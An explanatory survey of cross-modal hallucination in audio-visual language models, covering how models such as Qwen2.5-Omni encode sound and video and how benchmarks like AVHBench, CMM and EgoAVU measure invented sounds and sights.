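# Incongruent audio-video tests and cross-modal hallucination in omni-modal models

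## How omni-modal models take in sound and picture, and what a cross-modal hallucination is

An omni-modal model is a large language model that accepts video, audio and text in one input. Many papers call it an audio-visual large language model. A user can give it a clip with its soundtrack and ask what happens, who is speaking or what made a noise off camera. Some answers describe a sound that is not in the recording, usually one that a visible object would normally make. Less often, a model reports seeing an object that is not in the picture because its sound is on the soundtrack. To expose both errors, researchers build clips whose picture and sound disagree.

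*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a street scene. A blue car and a woman walking a dog are in view, but the only sound is an ambulance siren from outside the frame. When prompted to describe what can be seen and heard, the model mentions a car engine and a barking dog and leaves out the siren.

That scene is a diagram, but the paper also includes real outputs of the same kind. In one test, the researchers used Qwen2.5-Omni, the open model that most studies of the problem test. They gave it a video of a helicopter over a city with a soundtrack of a boy talking and a baby yelling. The model described the noise of the helicopter as "clear and distinct". It also mentioned a child speaking in the background, but not the baby. So the answer reflected part of the soundtrack, but the helicopter noise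 came from the picture.

### From soundtrack and frames to one sequence of tokens

Most omni-modal models have the same four parts, which *OmniScope* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, an audio encoder, a projector and a language model. Other papers call the projector an adapter or a connector. The language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The other three parts convert pictures and sound into vectors of the same length so that the language model can process them too.

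The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the model in the helicopter example processes video. The model first converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder, which started out as the encoder of the speech recognizer Whisper, condenses this chart into one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. A vision encoder cuts each video frame into square patches 14 pixels wide, computes a vector for each patch and merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one. Small learned layers called adapters then convert both kinds of vector into the language model's token space.

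Next comes the order. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the clip into chunks of two seconds and, within each chunk, puts the visual tokens first and the audio tokens after them. Every token carries a position code that marks its time in the clip in steps of 40 milliseconds. Leaving the interleaving aside, Selvakumar and colleagues write the whole input as

$$E = [E_V, E_A, E_t]$$

where $E_V$ stands for the visual tokens, $E_A$ for the audio tokens and $E_t$ for the text, including the question.

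The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every token draw on itself and the tokens before it, so that a token late in the sequence can end up carrying information about much of the clip. From the top layer's vector $h$ at the last position, the model computes

$$z = W_U h + b$$

which gives one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary ($W_U$ and $b$ are learned numbers). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the whole step until the answer is complete.

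Nothing in this chain ties a question to either the audio or the video stream. "What do you hear?" just adds a few tokens to the end of a sequence that already holds both streams, and only training can teach the model to base its answer on the audio tokens. Each two-second chunk also places its visual tokens before its audio tokens, so from the first layer on, the audio tokens can draw on the frames of the same chunk, while the visual tokens can draw only on the sound of earlier chunks.

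The training data also contain more picture than sound. The second of Qwen2.5-Omni's three pre-training stages added 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio data, and 100 billion of video with audio, the only portion in which picture and sound occur together. These counts somewhat overstate the imbalance between picture and sound, because a single frame can take several hundred tokens while a second of sound takes 25.

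Newer models keep the same layout. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio encoder that produces about one vector every 160 milliseconds, a quarter of the earlier rate, and an input that now includes written timestamps in seconds among the interleaved tokens. The model was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes an exception, a model with a single encoder for both streams, in which only the small first and last stages differ between picture and sound. Other models use no pre-trained encoders, although *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), which studies them, still calls separate encoders with a connector the dominant approach.

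### Two directions of error, and two errors that look similar

A cross-modal hallucination occurs when the content of one stream, audio or video, causes a model to report something false about the other. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions for such errors, named the two directions. In a video-driven audio hallucination, a model reports a sound because its usual source is visible, although the audio does not contain it. In an audio-driven video hallucination, a model reports an object or event as visible because it is audible, although the video does not show it. In questions about the first kind, the model must say whether something visible but silent is making sound in the audio. In questions about the second, it must say whether something audible but out of view is visible in the video.

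Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*. In one, a cat is on screen while a duck quacks on the soundtrack, and the model reports a meow. In the other, birdsong on the soundtrack leads the model to report a bird on screen when there is none.

An error is a cross-modal hallucination only if the other stream caused it, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show the cause. A model that mistakes the sound of a duck for a goose while the screen is blank has made an error within one stream. *LVOmniBench* (2026), a test on long videos, lists trouble with loudness, timbre and pitch alongside over-reliance on visual cues, and counts both as failures of audio perception. One way to check is to remove the other stream and ask again, as Kim and colleagues did with their own questions. If the model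 still makes the error, the other stream was not needed to produce it.

The wording of a question can also produce the answer. "Is the dog barking?" contains "dog" and "barking", which often appear together in the text a language model is trained on. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) therefore separates language-linked associations, which tie words to sights or sounds, from associations between visual objects and audio events that a model learns from video with sound. The prompt for the street scene names no object. It asks for a description of what can be seen and heard, which implies that something is audible but doesn't hint at a dog or an engine. If a model then mentions barking, the most likely source is the dog on the screen.

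### Why a good score on ordinary video proves little

In unedited footage, the picture predicts the sound. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, give the examples of barking dogs, falling objects and speaking faces. A model that recognizes any of these on screen and names the usual sound will nearly always be right, so on a test made of such footage, a model that ignores the soundtrack can score as well as one that uses it.

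Kim and Seo (2025), in *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, measured how many questions in existing audio-video tests can be answered from a single image. They gave GPT-4o the middle frame of each video without sound, asked every question twice, and counted an item as solvable only if both answers were right. GPT-4o solved about 76% of the items in AVQA, a set of questions about videos with sound, and 45% in Music-AVQA, which asks about musical performances. The figures were much lower for two recent tests, at 4% for WorldSense and 1% for AVSpeakerBench.

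These percentages will include a few lucky guesses, which the double run reduces but cannot eliminate. The share of questions that test the use of audio could also be smaller than the audit suggests, because an item that GPT-4o failed does not necessarily require sound. The answer may be in a different frame. Kim and Seo also trained the same video model with and without an audio encoder. On Music-AVQA, the version without sound scored 81.3% and the best version with sound scored 80.9%. Part of the reason may be that their encoder was built for speech, as they note, but such close scores still make this music benchmark a poor way to distinguish models that process sound from models that don't.

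Wen and colleagues call this pattern an audio-visual Clever Hans effect, in which a model's answers about sound appear to rest on the audio but come mainly from visual cues. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, involuntary movements by his questioners. When the questioner did not know the answer or was out of the horse's sight, Hans failed.

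The comparison with Clever Hans fits the way these models are tested better than it fits their inner workings. Pfungst separated two things that normally went together, the right answer and the questioner's knowledge of it. Researchers similarly separate sound from picture when they mute a video's soundtrack, swap it for another clip's or shift it in time. Most models that Wen and colleagues tested became much less accurate after such edits. Natural clips in which every sound comes from outside the frame would also work, but Selvakumar and colleagues point out that they are too rare for systematic tests. The comparison may not extend to what the subject knows, because Hans could not do arithmetic, whereas a model that names the wrong sound may well represent the right one somewhere in its layers.

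### The condition that an answer about sound must meet

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, put the requirement into a formula. Each question $Q$ has a designated stream, the one that the question asks about and that alone should decide the answer. For "Is there a cello sound?" it is the audio. In a notation simpler than theirs, write $D$ for the designated stream, $O$ for the other one and $A$ for the answer. A model uses the right stream if

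$$p(A \mid Q, D, O) = p(A \mid Q, D, O') \quad \text{for every possible } O'$$

This means that if the question and the designated stream stay fixed, replacing the other stream with anything else does not change the probability of any answer.

Suppose a model is asked the cello question about a clip in which a trumpet plays, and it gives "yes" a probability of 10% when the picture shows a trumpeter and 70% when it shows a cellist. The question and the sound are the same in both cases, so the picture accounts for the whole difference. If the probability rose only from 10% to 40%, the model would answer "no" both times and its accuracy would not change, but it would still violate the condition. Some experiments therefore measure probabilities as well as answers. On natural clips, even the larger violation rarely causes a wrong answer, because cellists on screen nearly always come with cello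 sounds. Ma and Lin observe that the same is true in training, where a model rewarded for correct answers gets the full reward even if it identifies the instrument by sight.

Because the formula covers every possible replacement, no finite number of clip pairs can prove that a model meets the condition, though a single pair can show that it doesn't. Meeting the condition also isn't enough for a good answer. A model that answers "yes" to everything meets it, as does one that labels every trumpet a cello whatever the screen shows. A test of invariance therefore has to be paired with a test of accuracy on clips whose sound and picture conflict.

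The condition may also seem too strict, because people use their eyes to make out faint or muffled sounds, which is sensible in unedited video. This objection is weaker for the questions to which Ma and Lin apply their formula, where the dataset's annotations specify which stream determines the answer. If the trumpet is plainly audible, a cello on the screen is no evidence about the sound. The objection is stronger when the recording is noisy, because a model that relies on the picture is then doing something closer to reasonable inference than to hallucination.

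### Three possible causes of an invented sound

When a model reports a meow over a quacking duck, at least three faults could be responsible. The first is that the model never encoded the sound in a form that the language model could use. This is plausible for some early systems. Kim and colleagues note that PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA, two of the models they tested, had no audio in their training data, so the language model had little chance to learn what the audio encoder's vectors meant. Information can also be lost after the encoder. *SonicBench* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that test what information vectors contain, and found rich acoustic cues in the encoders of audio language models. It attributes part of the loss to the point where those vectors enter the language model.

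A second possibility is that the model encoded the quacking correctly and the picture overrode it. Selvakumar and colleagues favor this explanation because they found the names of the correct sounds in the hidden states of models whose written descriptions left those sounds out. Mi and colleagues report that between 32% and 74% of wrong answers became correct when they withheld the competing stream, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the error. But their questions allowed only "yes" or "no", so a wrong answer that changed for any reason became correct.

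The third candidate is a default answer, which the model gives whatever the input. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to every question about sounds in *AVHBench* and scored 50%, because "yes" was correct for half of them. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni, a successor of Qwen2.5-Omni, classified 98% of the clips with shifted sound as synchronized. If such a model answers "yes" when asked whether the cat is meowing, that is no evidence that the cat on the screen influenced the answer.

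The three explanations predict different results. A default answer stays the same when the picture is replaced, while an answer that comes from the picture changes with it. If the picture overrode a well-encoded sound, a probe should detect the quacking in the hidden states, and the correct answer should return once the picture is removed. If the model never encoded the quacking, the probe should not detect it, and a blank screen should not help. Real failures can combine all three, since a weakly encoded sound is easier to override and a bias toward "yes" can decide a close case. The cause also affects which repairs can work, because weakening the picture's influence cannot restore a sound that never reached the language model.

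## Invented sounds in descriptions of unedited video

The most direct way to look for invented sounds is to give a model an ordinary video, ask what it hears and compare the answer with the soundtrack. Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024) were the first to define and count such errors, in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*. They asked Video-LLaMA, an early omni-modal model, "What do you hear?" for each of the 1,000 test clips in FAVDBench, a collection of videos for testing descriptions of both picture and sound. They then labeled every answer by hand as hallucinated or not.

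About a third of the answers contained a hallucination (323 according to the body of the paper, 332 according to its abstract). The researchers sorted these by what was wrong. In some, Video-LLaMA got both the source and the action wrong, as when it reported a baby crying. In others, only the action was wrong, as when it reported a woman playing a harp who was audible but not playing one. Most often the action was right and the source wrong, as when it called a tuba a trumpet. In many errors of this last type, it named a common instrument, such as a piano, violin or drum, instead of a rarer one.

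Nishimura and colleagues define an audio hallucination as a description of sound that relies only on the picture. However, their labels record only whether a sentence fits the clip, so they don't establish whether the model relied on the picture. Some of their examples fit the definition poorly. The clip with the invented crying shows no baby, so the model cannot have inferred the sound from seeing one. The trumpet could be a mistake about the tuba's sound or its appearance. Video-LLaMA's training data also contained no audio, so the model may have had little usable information about the sound.

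### A detector that never sees the picture

Nishimura and colleagues also tried to find the hallucinated sentences automatically. They used two versions of CLAP, a type of model trained on recordings and their captions. CLAP converts a recording into a vector $h_a$ and a sentence into a vector $h_t$, and the two vectors point in similar directions if the sentence fits the recording. The detector flags a sentence as hallucinated if

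$$\cos(h_a, h_t) < \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the researchers set separately for each version. Since CLAP takes no video, nothing on the screen can influence the result.

Without further training, this worked badly. The two versions had F1 scores of 52 and 53 out of 100. F1 combines the share of hallucinated sentences that a detector catches with the share of the sentences it flags that are in fact hallucinated. Random guessing scored 40, but flagging every sentence would have scored about 50, because a third of the sentences were hallucinated. The better version caught 84% of the hallucinations but also flagged 220 faithful sentences, about two-thirds of those in the test.

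The researchers raised the best F1 score substantially, to 88, by adding small layers on top of CLAP and training only those layers on 400 of the labeled sentences. All the sentences were one model's answers to one question, so the detector might do worse on the longer descriptions that newer models write. It still confused sounds that are hard to tell apart by ear, such as a lawnmower and a tractor. Nishimura and colleagues suggest giving the detector visual information for such cases. This would help distinguish the lawnmower from the tractor, but the detector could then also infer sounds from the picture that are not in the audio.

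### First-person video

Unlike the camera in most footage, one worn by a person doing chores often isn't pointed at whatever is making the noise. It swings with the wearer's movements and has a narrow view, and objects or the wearer's hands can block it. A tap may be running behind the wearer, or a blender may be only a blur. Seth, Mei and colleagues argue in *EgoAVU* (2026) that sound is especially useful here because it continues when its source is blurred or out of view. First-person video is therefore one of the few kinds of unedited footage in which sound and picture regularly carry different information.

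In a second paper, *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at invented sounds. They took 300 clips covering 50 kinds of scene from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, and asked 1,000 targeted questions about them, some about sounds that were present and others about plausible sounds that were absent.

Language models did most of the question writing. Qwen2.5-Omni captioned the soundtrack in ten-second pieces. Llama 3 then compared the captions with Ego4D's notes, in which people had written down what the camera wearer was doing and when. It classed a sound as foreground if it matched an action, such as a mechanical noise while the wearer used a blender, and as background if it had no match, such as wind, music or a bell. Finally, it wrote the questions. For a kitchen scene in which nothing was frying,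 it might ask where the hissing sound was coming from, and the correct answer would be that there was no hissing.

The researchers asked four models the questions and used GPT-4o to grade the answers, after finding that its grades matched human grades more often than those from two simpler scoring methods did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Sounds asked about | Qwen2.5-Omni | VideoLLaMA2 | MiniCPM | ImageBind-LLM |
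|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground, present | 56.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 28.5 |
| Foreground, absent | 27.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Background, present | 63.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 | 44.5 |
| Background, absent | 39.5 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 20.5 |

Even the best model answered nearly three-quarters of the questions about absent foreground sounds incorrectly. It might invent sounds at a different rate in a free description, because many of the questions assume that the sound is present. When the researchers asked where the music was coming from in a clip without music, VideoLLaMA2 said the person's handbag. Qwen2.5-Omni was unsure and suggested a speaker on the bed, or perhaps a phone or radio. A handbag is an unusual source of music, so VideoLLaMA2 seems to have accepted the question's premise that there was music and used the picture only to choose a source.

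Seth and colleagues note that the models did better on background sounds than on foreground sounds, and conclude that the models rely on visual cues. This makes sense for absent sounds. A plausible foreground sound usually has a possible source in view, which could lead a model to report it, and three of the four models did do worse on absent foreground sounds. For sounds that were present, though, relying on the picture should have made the foreground questions easier, since the source was more likely to be visible. The difference may come from the questions. Those about foreground sounds asked for the source, while those about background sounds could just ask the model to confirm that the sound was there, which a model that tends to answer "yes" gets right. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier first-person benchmark, gives some reason to suspect such a tendency,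 since the wrong answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM leaned toward "yes".

The labels could also miss sounds, because a sound counted as present only if Qwen2.5-Omni had mentioned it in a caption. If it missed a faint hiss, a model that correctly reported the hiss would be marked wrong. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand, but their aim was to remove repetitive and badly worded ones. Qwen2.5-Omni was also one of the four models tested, and its lead on sounds that were present may come partly from having already recognized those sounds when given the audio alone.

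Annotators verified all 3,000 questions in *EgoAVU* by hand, so low accuracy on them is not just a product of unchecked labels. Some are yes-or-no questions about things that may not be in the clip. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 34% of these correctly for sounds, compared with 50% for objects and 44% for actions. Other models scored between 16% and 25% on sounds. But random guessing would score about 50%, so scores this far below it suggest that the models favored one answer.

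### Silence about real sounds

A model can avoid inventing sounds by mentioning very few. *AudioCapBench* (2026), which tests descriptions of audio without video, found this pattern in OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-4o mini scored best on avoiding hallucinations but worst on accuracy and completeness, because its descriptions were short and generic. Tests that count invented sounds should therefore also count missed ones.

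Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception*, counted the sounds missing from models' descriptions of unedited video, separating sounds with a visible source from those without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 27% of the sounds with a visible source and 47% of the others. Qwen2.5-Omni missed 61% and 91%, respectively. On another test set, they measured hallucinations, counting invented sights and sounds together. VideoLLaMA2 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 9%, but missed 57% of what was in the clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13% and missed 18%.

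Tests of newer models also find that sound effects are a weak point, but their scores reveal less about invented sounds. *AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' descriptions of 1,226 videos with human annotators' descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned 80% of the speech but only 32% of the sound effects, and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned only 28% of the sound effects. The score counts the real events that a description includes, so invented sounds do not lower it. *OmniCapBench* (2026) has models list sounds with start and end times, matches the list against a reference, and penalizes extra events. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 score of 63, and the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni scored 54. However, 82% of the reference events are dialogue, so these scores depend far more on speech than on other sounds.

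### Why the cause stays unknown

A model can often guess the right sound from the picture alone, as Baid, Xue and Grauman note in *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026), and counting errors misses these correct guesses. Results from Yan and colleagues suggest that they may be common. Qwen2.5-Omni mentioned about 39% of the sounds whose source was visible but only 9% of the others. Loudness may explain part of that gap, since a source outside the frame is often farther away, but guessing could well explain part of it too.

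Someone must also decide what is audible, which is difficult when sounds are faint or overlap. When Yan and colleagues compared two audio models on 300 human-labeled clips, the two models' labels barely matched, with an agreement of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining their outputs and having Gemini 2.5 Flash check the result brought the labels much closer to the human ones, and adding visual information brought them closer still. However, the picture can also suggest a sound to the labeler that isn't audible. Human checks are limited by time. According to the supplement to *EgoAVU*, annotators spent two to three minutes on each video, while the videos last four minutes on average.

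Even with an accurate label, the type of error a model made can be disputed. In an example from Selvakumar and colleagues, the soundtrack contained horses neighing and trotting, and the model described snapping wood followed by growls and grunts. The judge accepted the grunts as neighing, marked the trotting as missed and marked the snapping wood as hallucinated. But the model may have misheard the trotting as snapping wood, in which case it invented no sound and the judge counted one mistake as two.

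The larger problem is that these studies mostly leave the clip unedited, so they can't separate the influence of the picture from other causes. Models also invent sounds when there is no picture. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026), a paper on models that take only audio and text, distinguishes sounds that a model adds because they commonly go with the scene from sounds that have no basis in the recording. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tests for both by asking about absent sounds that would suit a recording, such as a cow mooing in the countryside, and absent sounds that would not, such as beeping. An omni-modal model could make either kind of error even if the video had no influence on its answer.

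Withholding one stream gives a first indication of the cause. *EgoAVU* had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the sound and the picture of 200 clips separately and then together. The joint descriptions left out or got wrong 54% of the sounds that the model had described from the audio alone, but only 25% of the visual details. Describing both together therefore harms the description of sound more, though the figures don't separate missing sounds from wrong ones.

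Seth and colleagues give a single example that comes closer to the question. They asked VideoLLaMA2 to describe the sounds in a clip that showed digging tools, once without the soundtrack and once with it. The model reported digging both times, although the soundtrack contained none. With the soundtrack, it also wrongly reported a dog barking. The tools on screen are the likely source of the digging error, since the model made it even without audio. The barking appeared only with the soundtrack, so the model may have misidentified a noise in it. The answer to the intact clip alone would not distinguish these two kinds of error.

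## Yes-or-no benchmarks of invented sounds and invented sights

In a yes-or-no benchmark, researchers control which sounds and sights the model's answers cover, which they can't do when it describes a clip freely. They pick an object, establish beforehand whether it is visible and whether it is audible, and ask the model about it. This lets them concentrate on cases in which sound and picture disagree, such as a parked car with its engine off, and score the answers without a judge.

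### Sorting objects by sight and sound

Kim and colleagues built *AVHBench* from the test clips of two collections, VALOR and AudioCaps, whose captions describe what is audible. An image-tagging model listed the objects visible in each clip. GPT-4 then compared the tags with the caption and sorted the objects into three groups: visible and making sound, visible but silent, and heard but not seen. GPT-4 was told to treat anything in the caption as in view if it also appeared among the tags, and as out of view otherwise. In one example, a man talking on screen is visible and making sound, the car and the road behind him are visible but silent, and a bird chirping off camera is heard but not seen.

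Few ordinary clips contain sounds from outside the frame, so Kim and colleagues added clips whose soundtracks they had swapped with those of other videos. The final set has 1,106 real and 1,030 swapped videos. They wrote 5,302 questions about these videos, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no".

| Question | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object making sound? | Visible and making sound | Visible but silent | 2,290 |
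| Is the object visible? | Heard and visible | Heard but not visible | 1,136 |
| Do sound and picture match? | Original soundtrack | Swapped soundtrack | 1,876 |

A fourth task asks for a one-sentence description of sights and sounds, with 1,106 reference captions.

The labels depend on what the captions and tags include. If a caption leaves out a quiet engine, the car is wrongly marked as silent, and if the tagger misses a small bird, the bird is wrongly marked as absent. Human annotators checked the output twice, after the sorting and after the question writing, and corrected or discarded bad items. The sounds are mostly environmental, such as barking and engine noise. Kim and colleagues left out speech content, which a later benchmark covers.

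### The model that always said "yes"

Video-LLaMA also defaulted to "yes" on the other *AVHBench* questions, giving that answer to 99.9% of those about sight and all of those about matching, as well as defaulting to it on sound. Its accuracy was about 50% on all three kinds, and its recall, the share of "yes" items it got right, was 100%.

Such a model can look respectable on some measures. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct, was 50%, and the F1 score that combines the two comes to

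$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

On the sound questions, PandaGPT was 11 points more accurate than Video-LLaMA, but its F1 score was only 2 points higher. F1 does not count correct "no" answers about absent sounds, which matter most here.

Video-LLaMA's answers are consistent with extreme cross-modal hallucination, but also with always answering "yes" regardless of the input. The object in a sound question is always visible, whether or not it is making noise, so a model that reported every visible object as audible would answer "yes" each time. It would get the same scores as a model that ignored both the audio and the video and answered "yes" by default. The same is true of the sight questions, where the object is always audible.

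Two further tests by Kim and colleagues partly explain Video-LLaMA's "yes" answers. When they removed the picture, its share of "yes" answers to the sound questions fell from 100% to 86%, so the picture affected some answers. They also replaced the audio and video with captions written by two other models and gave these to Video-LLaMA's language model. It then answered "yes" to 41% of the sound questions and 43% of the sight questions, and its accuracy rose to 62% and 67%. The language model therefore had no fixed preference for "yes", but defaulted to it when the clip arrived as vectors from the encoders, possibly because it could not interpret them well.

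### What happened when the picture was missing

Several 2024 models scored higher on *AVHBench* when they received only the audio or only the video, whichever the question was about. OneLLM's accuracy rose from 44% to 60% on questions about sounds and from 54% to 77% on questions about sights, although the version tested had not been trained on audio and video together. Three stronger models that Kim and colleagues added later gained less, between 1 and 6 points.

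Accuracy hides much of what changed. In a balanced set, the overall share of "yes" answers, $y$, is the average of the share among items that are present, $r$ (the recall), and the share among items that are absent, $f$. It follows that

$$f = 2y - r$$

This gives the rate at which a model reports absent sounds. The table applies it to the published figures for the sound questions.

| Percentage of "yes" answers | Video-SALMONN | VideoLLaMA2 | Gemini Flash |
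|---|---|---|---|
| Sound present, with picture | 77 | 87 | 95 |
| Sound present, audio only | 57 | 76 | 94 |
| Sound absent, with picture | 47 | 38 | 69 |
| Sound absent, audio only | 24 | 17 | 64 |

Adding the picture made Video-SALMONN much more likely to report a sound, whether or not the sound was there. Its false reports rose by about 23 percentage points and its misses fell by about 20, so its accuracy barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.2%. The picture affected about a fifth of the answers, which the accuracy score alone doesn't show. VideoLLaMA2 changed in a similar way, but its false reports rose more than its misses fell by a wider margin, and it lost about 6 points of accuracy.

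Gemini Flash had the most false reports of the three models, but the video explains few of them, because the model confirmed 64% of the absent sounds when given only the audio. Most of its false reports must come from the wording of the question, a bias toward answering "yes" or poor sound recognition.

### Two causes and six categories

*AVHBench* sorts its questions by the direction of the error. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (preprint October 2024, NeurIPS 2025) sorts the questions in its benchmark, CMM, by suspected cause. The first cause is overreliance on one modality, in which a model may rely too heavily on the picture, the sound or its knowledge of language. In the example for language, a video shows someone skateboarding with shoes on their fingers. Models said "yes" when asked whether they saw shoes worn on feet, because that is where shoes usually are.

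The second suspected cause is a spurious correlation, in which a model has learned that two things go together and reports one because it detects the other. It may report a phone because it sees a person, a bark because it hears a dog whimper, or a tree because it hears birdsong. To measure how strongly two things $i$ and $j$ go together, the researchers used the captions in training data. If $S_i$ is the set of captions that mention $i$, the score for the pair is

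$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i| + |S_j|}$$

and they add up such scores over the relevant pairs in a sample. Three open models gave more false answers when the total was higher. This is a correlation across questions, and pairs that are common in captions may also be harder to tell apart.

Each cause has three categories of 200 clips, collected by hand. Each clip has two questions, one about something present and one about something absent, for 2,400 questions in all. In one category, an object is visible but silent. For example, a video shows a man planning a woodworking project with a hammer in view, but the soundtrack contains only speech and birdsong, so the absent sound is hammering. Clips for this category came from AudioCaps, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the object was silent. They also used AudioCaps for the reverse case, in which something is audible but not visible.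 One example has thunder on the soundtrack and dark clouds in the picture, but no lightning.

CMM scores questions about present and absent things separately, which makes a default answer easy to spot. Perception accuracy is the percentage of present things that a model confirms, and hallucination resistance is the percentage of absent things that it rejects. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100 on perception accuracy and 0 on hallucination resistance. The table shows results for the two categories closest to *AVHBench*, which cover sounds suggested by the picture and sights suggested by the sound.

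| Model | Present sounds confirmed | Absent sounds rejected | Present sights confirmed | Absent sights rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5 | 34.0 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.0 | 36.5 | 90.5 | 86.5 |
| Reka Core | 35.6 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| FAVOR | 89.0 | 21.5 | 92.0 | 43.5 |
| GroundingGPT | 99.5 | 1.0 | 98.5 | 23.5 |

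All six models rejected absent sounds less often than absent sights. A greater tendency to say "yes" about sounds cannot fully explain this gap, because five of the six also confirmed present sounds less often than present sights. Reka Core did little better than chance on sounds. It looks resistant to hallucinating them because it usually said "no", even about sounds that were present.

Across all six categories, Gemini 1.5 Flash confirmed 88% of what was present and rejected 64% of what was absent. VideoLLaMA2 confirmed 72% and rejected 81%. Both models date from 2024, and no other model in the table is newer, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

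The categories are less distinct than their names. A false report of hammering could come from trusting the picture too much or from having learned that hammers and hammering go together, and these two causes may well be the same. The questions differ mainly in how the researchers found them. The audio-only results also make the visual results harder to interpret, because Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected just 14.5% of absent sounds in clips with no picture, a lower rate than in clips with a misleading picture. The audio-only items were probably harder, since they include pairs such as whimpering and barking, but the model still invented sounds at a high rate without visual prompting.

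*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* tests cause more directly by altering the clips. For the hammer clip, the probability of a false "yes" fell as the video became blurrier, which ties the answer to what the picture showed. Adding noise to the thunderstorm's soundtrack likewise made a false report of lightning less likely. Blurring the finger-skateboarding video, however, made the false answer more likely, as one would expect if the model was filling a gap with general knowledge. These are single examples, so they show that each mechanism can occur but not how often it does.

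### One silent instrument in an ensemble

In ordinary footage, a visible but silent object is often one that nobody would expect to hear, such as a road. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case. The researchers collected 39 videos of several instruments playing together and muted one instrument throughout each video. A clip might show a musician bowing a cello while only the other instruments are audible. For this part of their benchmark, AV-ConfuseBench, they wrote 73 questions of the form "Is there a cello sound?" The prompt also told the models that some instrument had been muted.

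Even with that warning, most models said they could hear the missing instrument. VideoLLaMA2 was right on 3% of the questions, Baichuan-Omni on 5%, Qwen2.5-Omni on 10%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 29% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 69%. The paper's table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an error rate of 31.5%, but its text gives 38%.

These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer is always "no". A model that said "no" to everything would get 100%, and Video-LLaMA, which says "yes" by default, would get 0%. There are no matching questions about the instruments that are still playing, so the result for Qwen2.5-Omni could reflect the sight of the cello, a bias towards "yes" or an inability to pick out one instrument from a mixture. Muting a single instrument is also more delicate than replacing a whole soundtrack, and if a trace of the cello remained, "yes" would not be entirely wrong.

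A second part of the benchmark avoids the yes-or-no format. Ye and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, thunder or an electric drill, and asked models to describe what could be seen and heard. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 4.3 for describing the picture and 1.0 for describing the sound, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.7 and 2.8. A preference for "yes" cannot explain the results of this open-ended task, but weak recognition of the sounds could.

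### Speech that describes something else

In all these tests a sound is evidence that something is happening now, but speech can be about things that are out of view, already done or still to come. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models confuse what a speaker mentions with what the video shows.

The benchmark uses narrated cooking videos from YouCook2, cut into single steps, with the speech transcribed. Mismatched clips carry narration from other clips, so a cook might talk about boiling noodles while frying meat patties. A GPT model proposed objects and actions for the questions, and people checked the results. Of the 2,405 questions, 1,422 concern the content of the speech and 983 concern its timing.

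Three tasks deal with content. In the first, the question is whether the speech describes the events in the video. In the second, the question is whether an object is visible, and the "no" items name an object that the speaker mentions but the video does not show. The third combines an action from one stream with an object from the other, and the question is whether the resulting event is visible. If the speaker mentions slicing and the video shows dough, the question might be about slicing dough.

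| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | VideoLLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech matches video | 93.1 | 55.1 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Object visible | 86.1 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 67.6 |
| Combined event visible | 78.6 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 73.0 |

Qwen3-Omni accepted every matching clip as a match, but also about nine out of ten mismatched ones, so it did worse than its predecessor. On the object questions, it reported about 38% of the things that were only mentioned, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted about half of the combined events, none of which took place.

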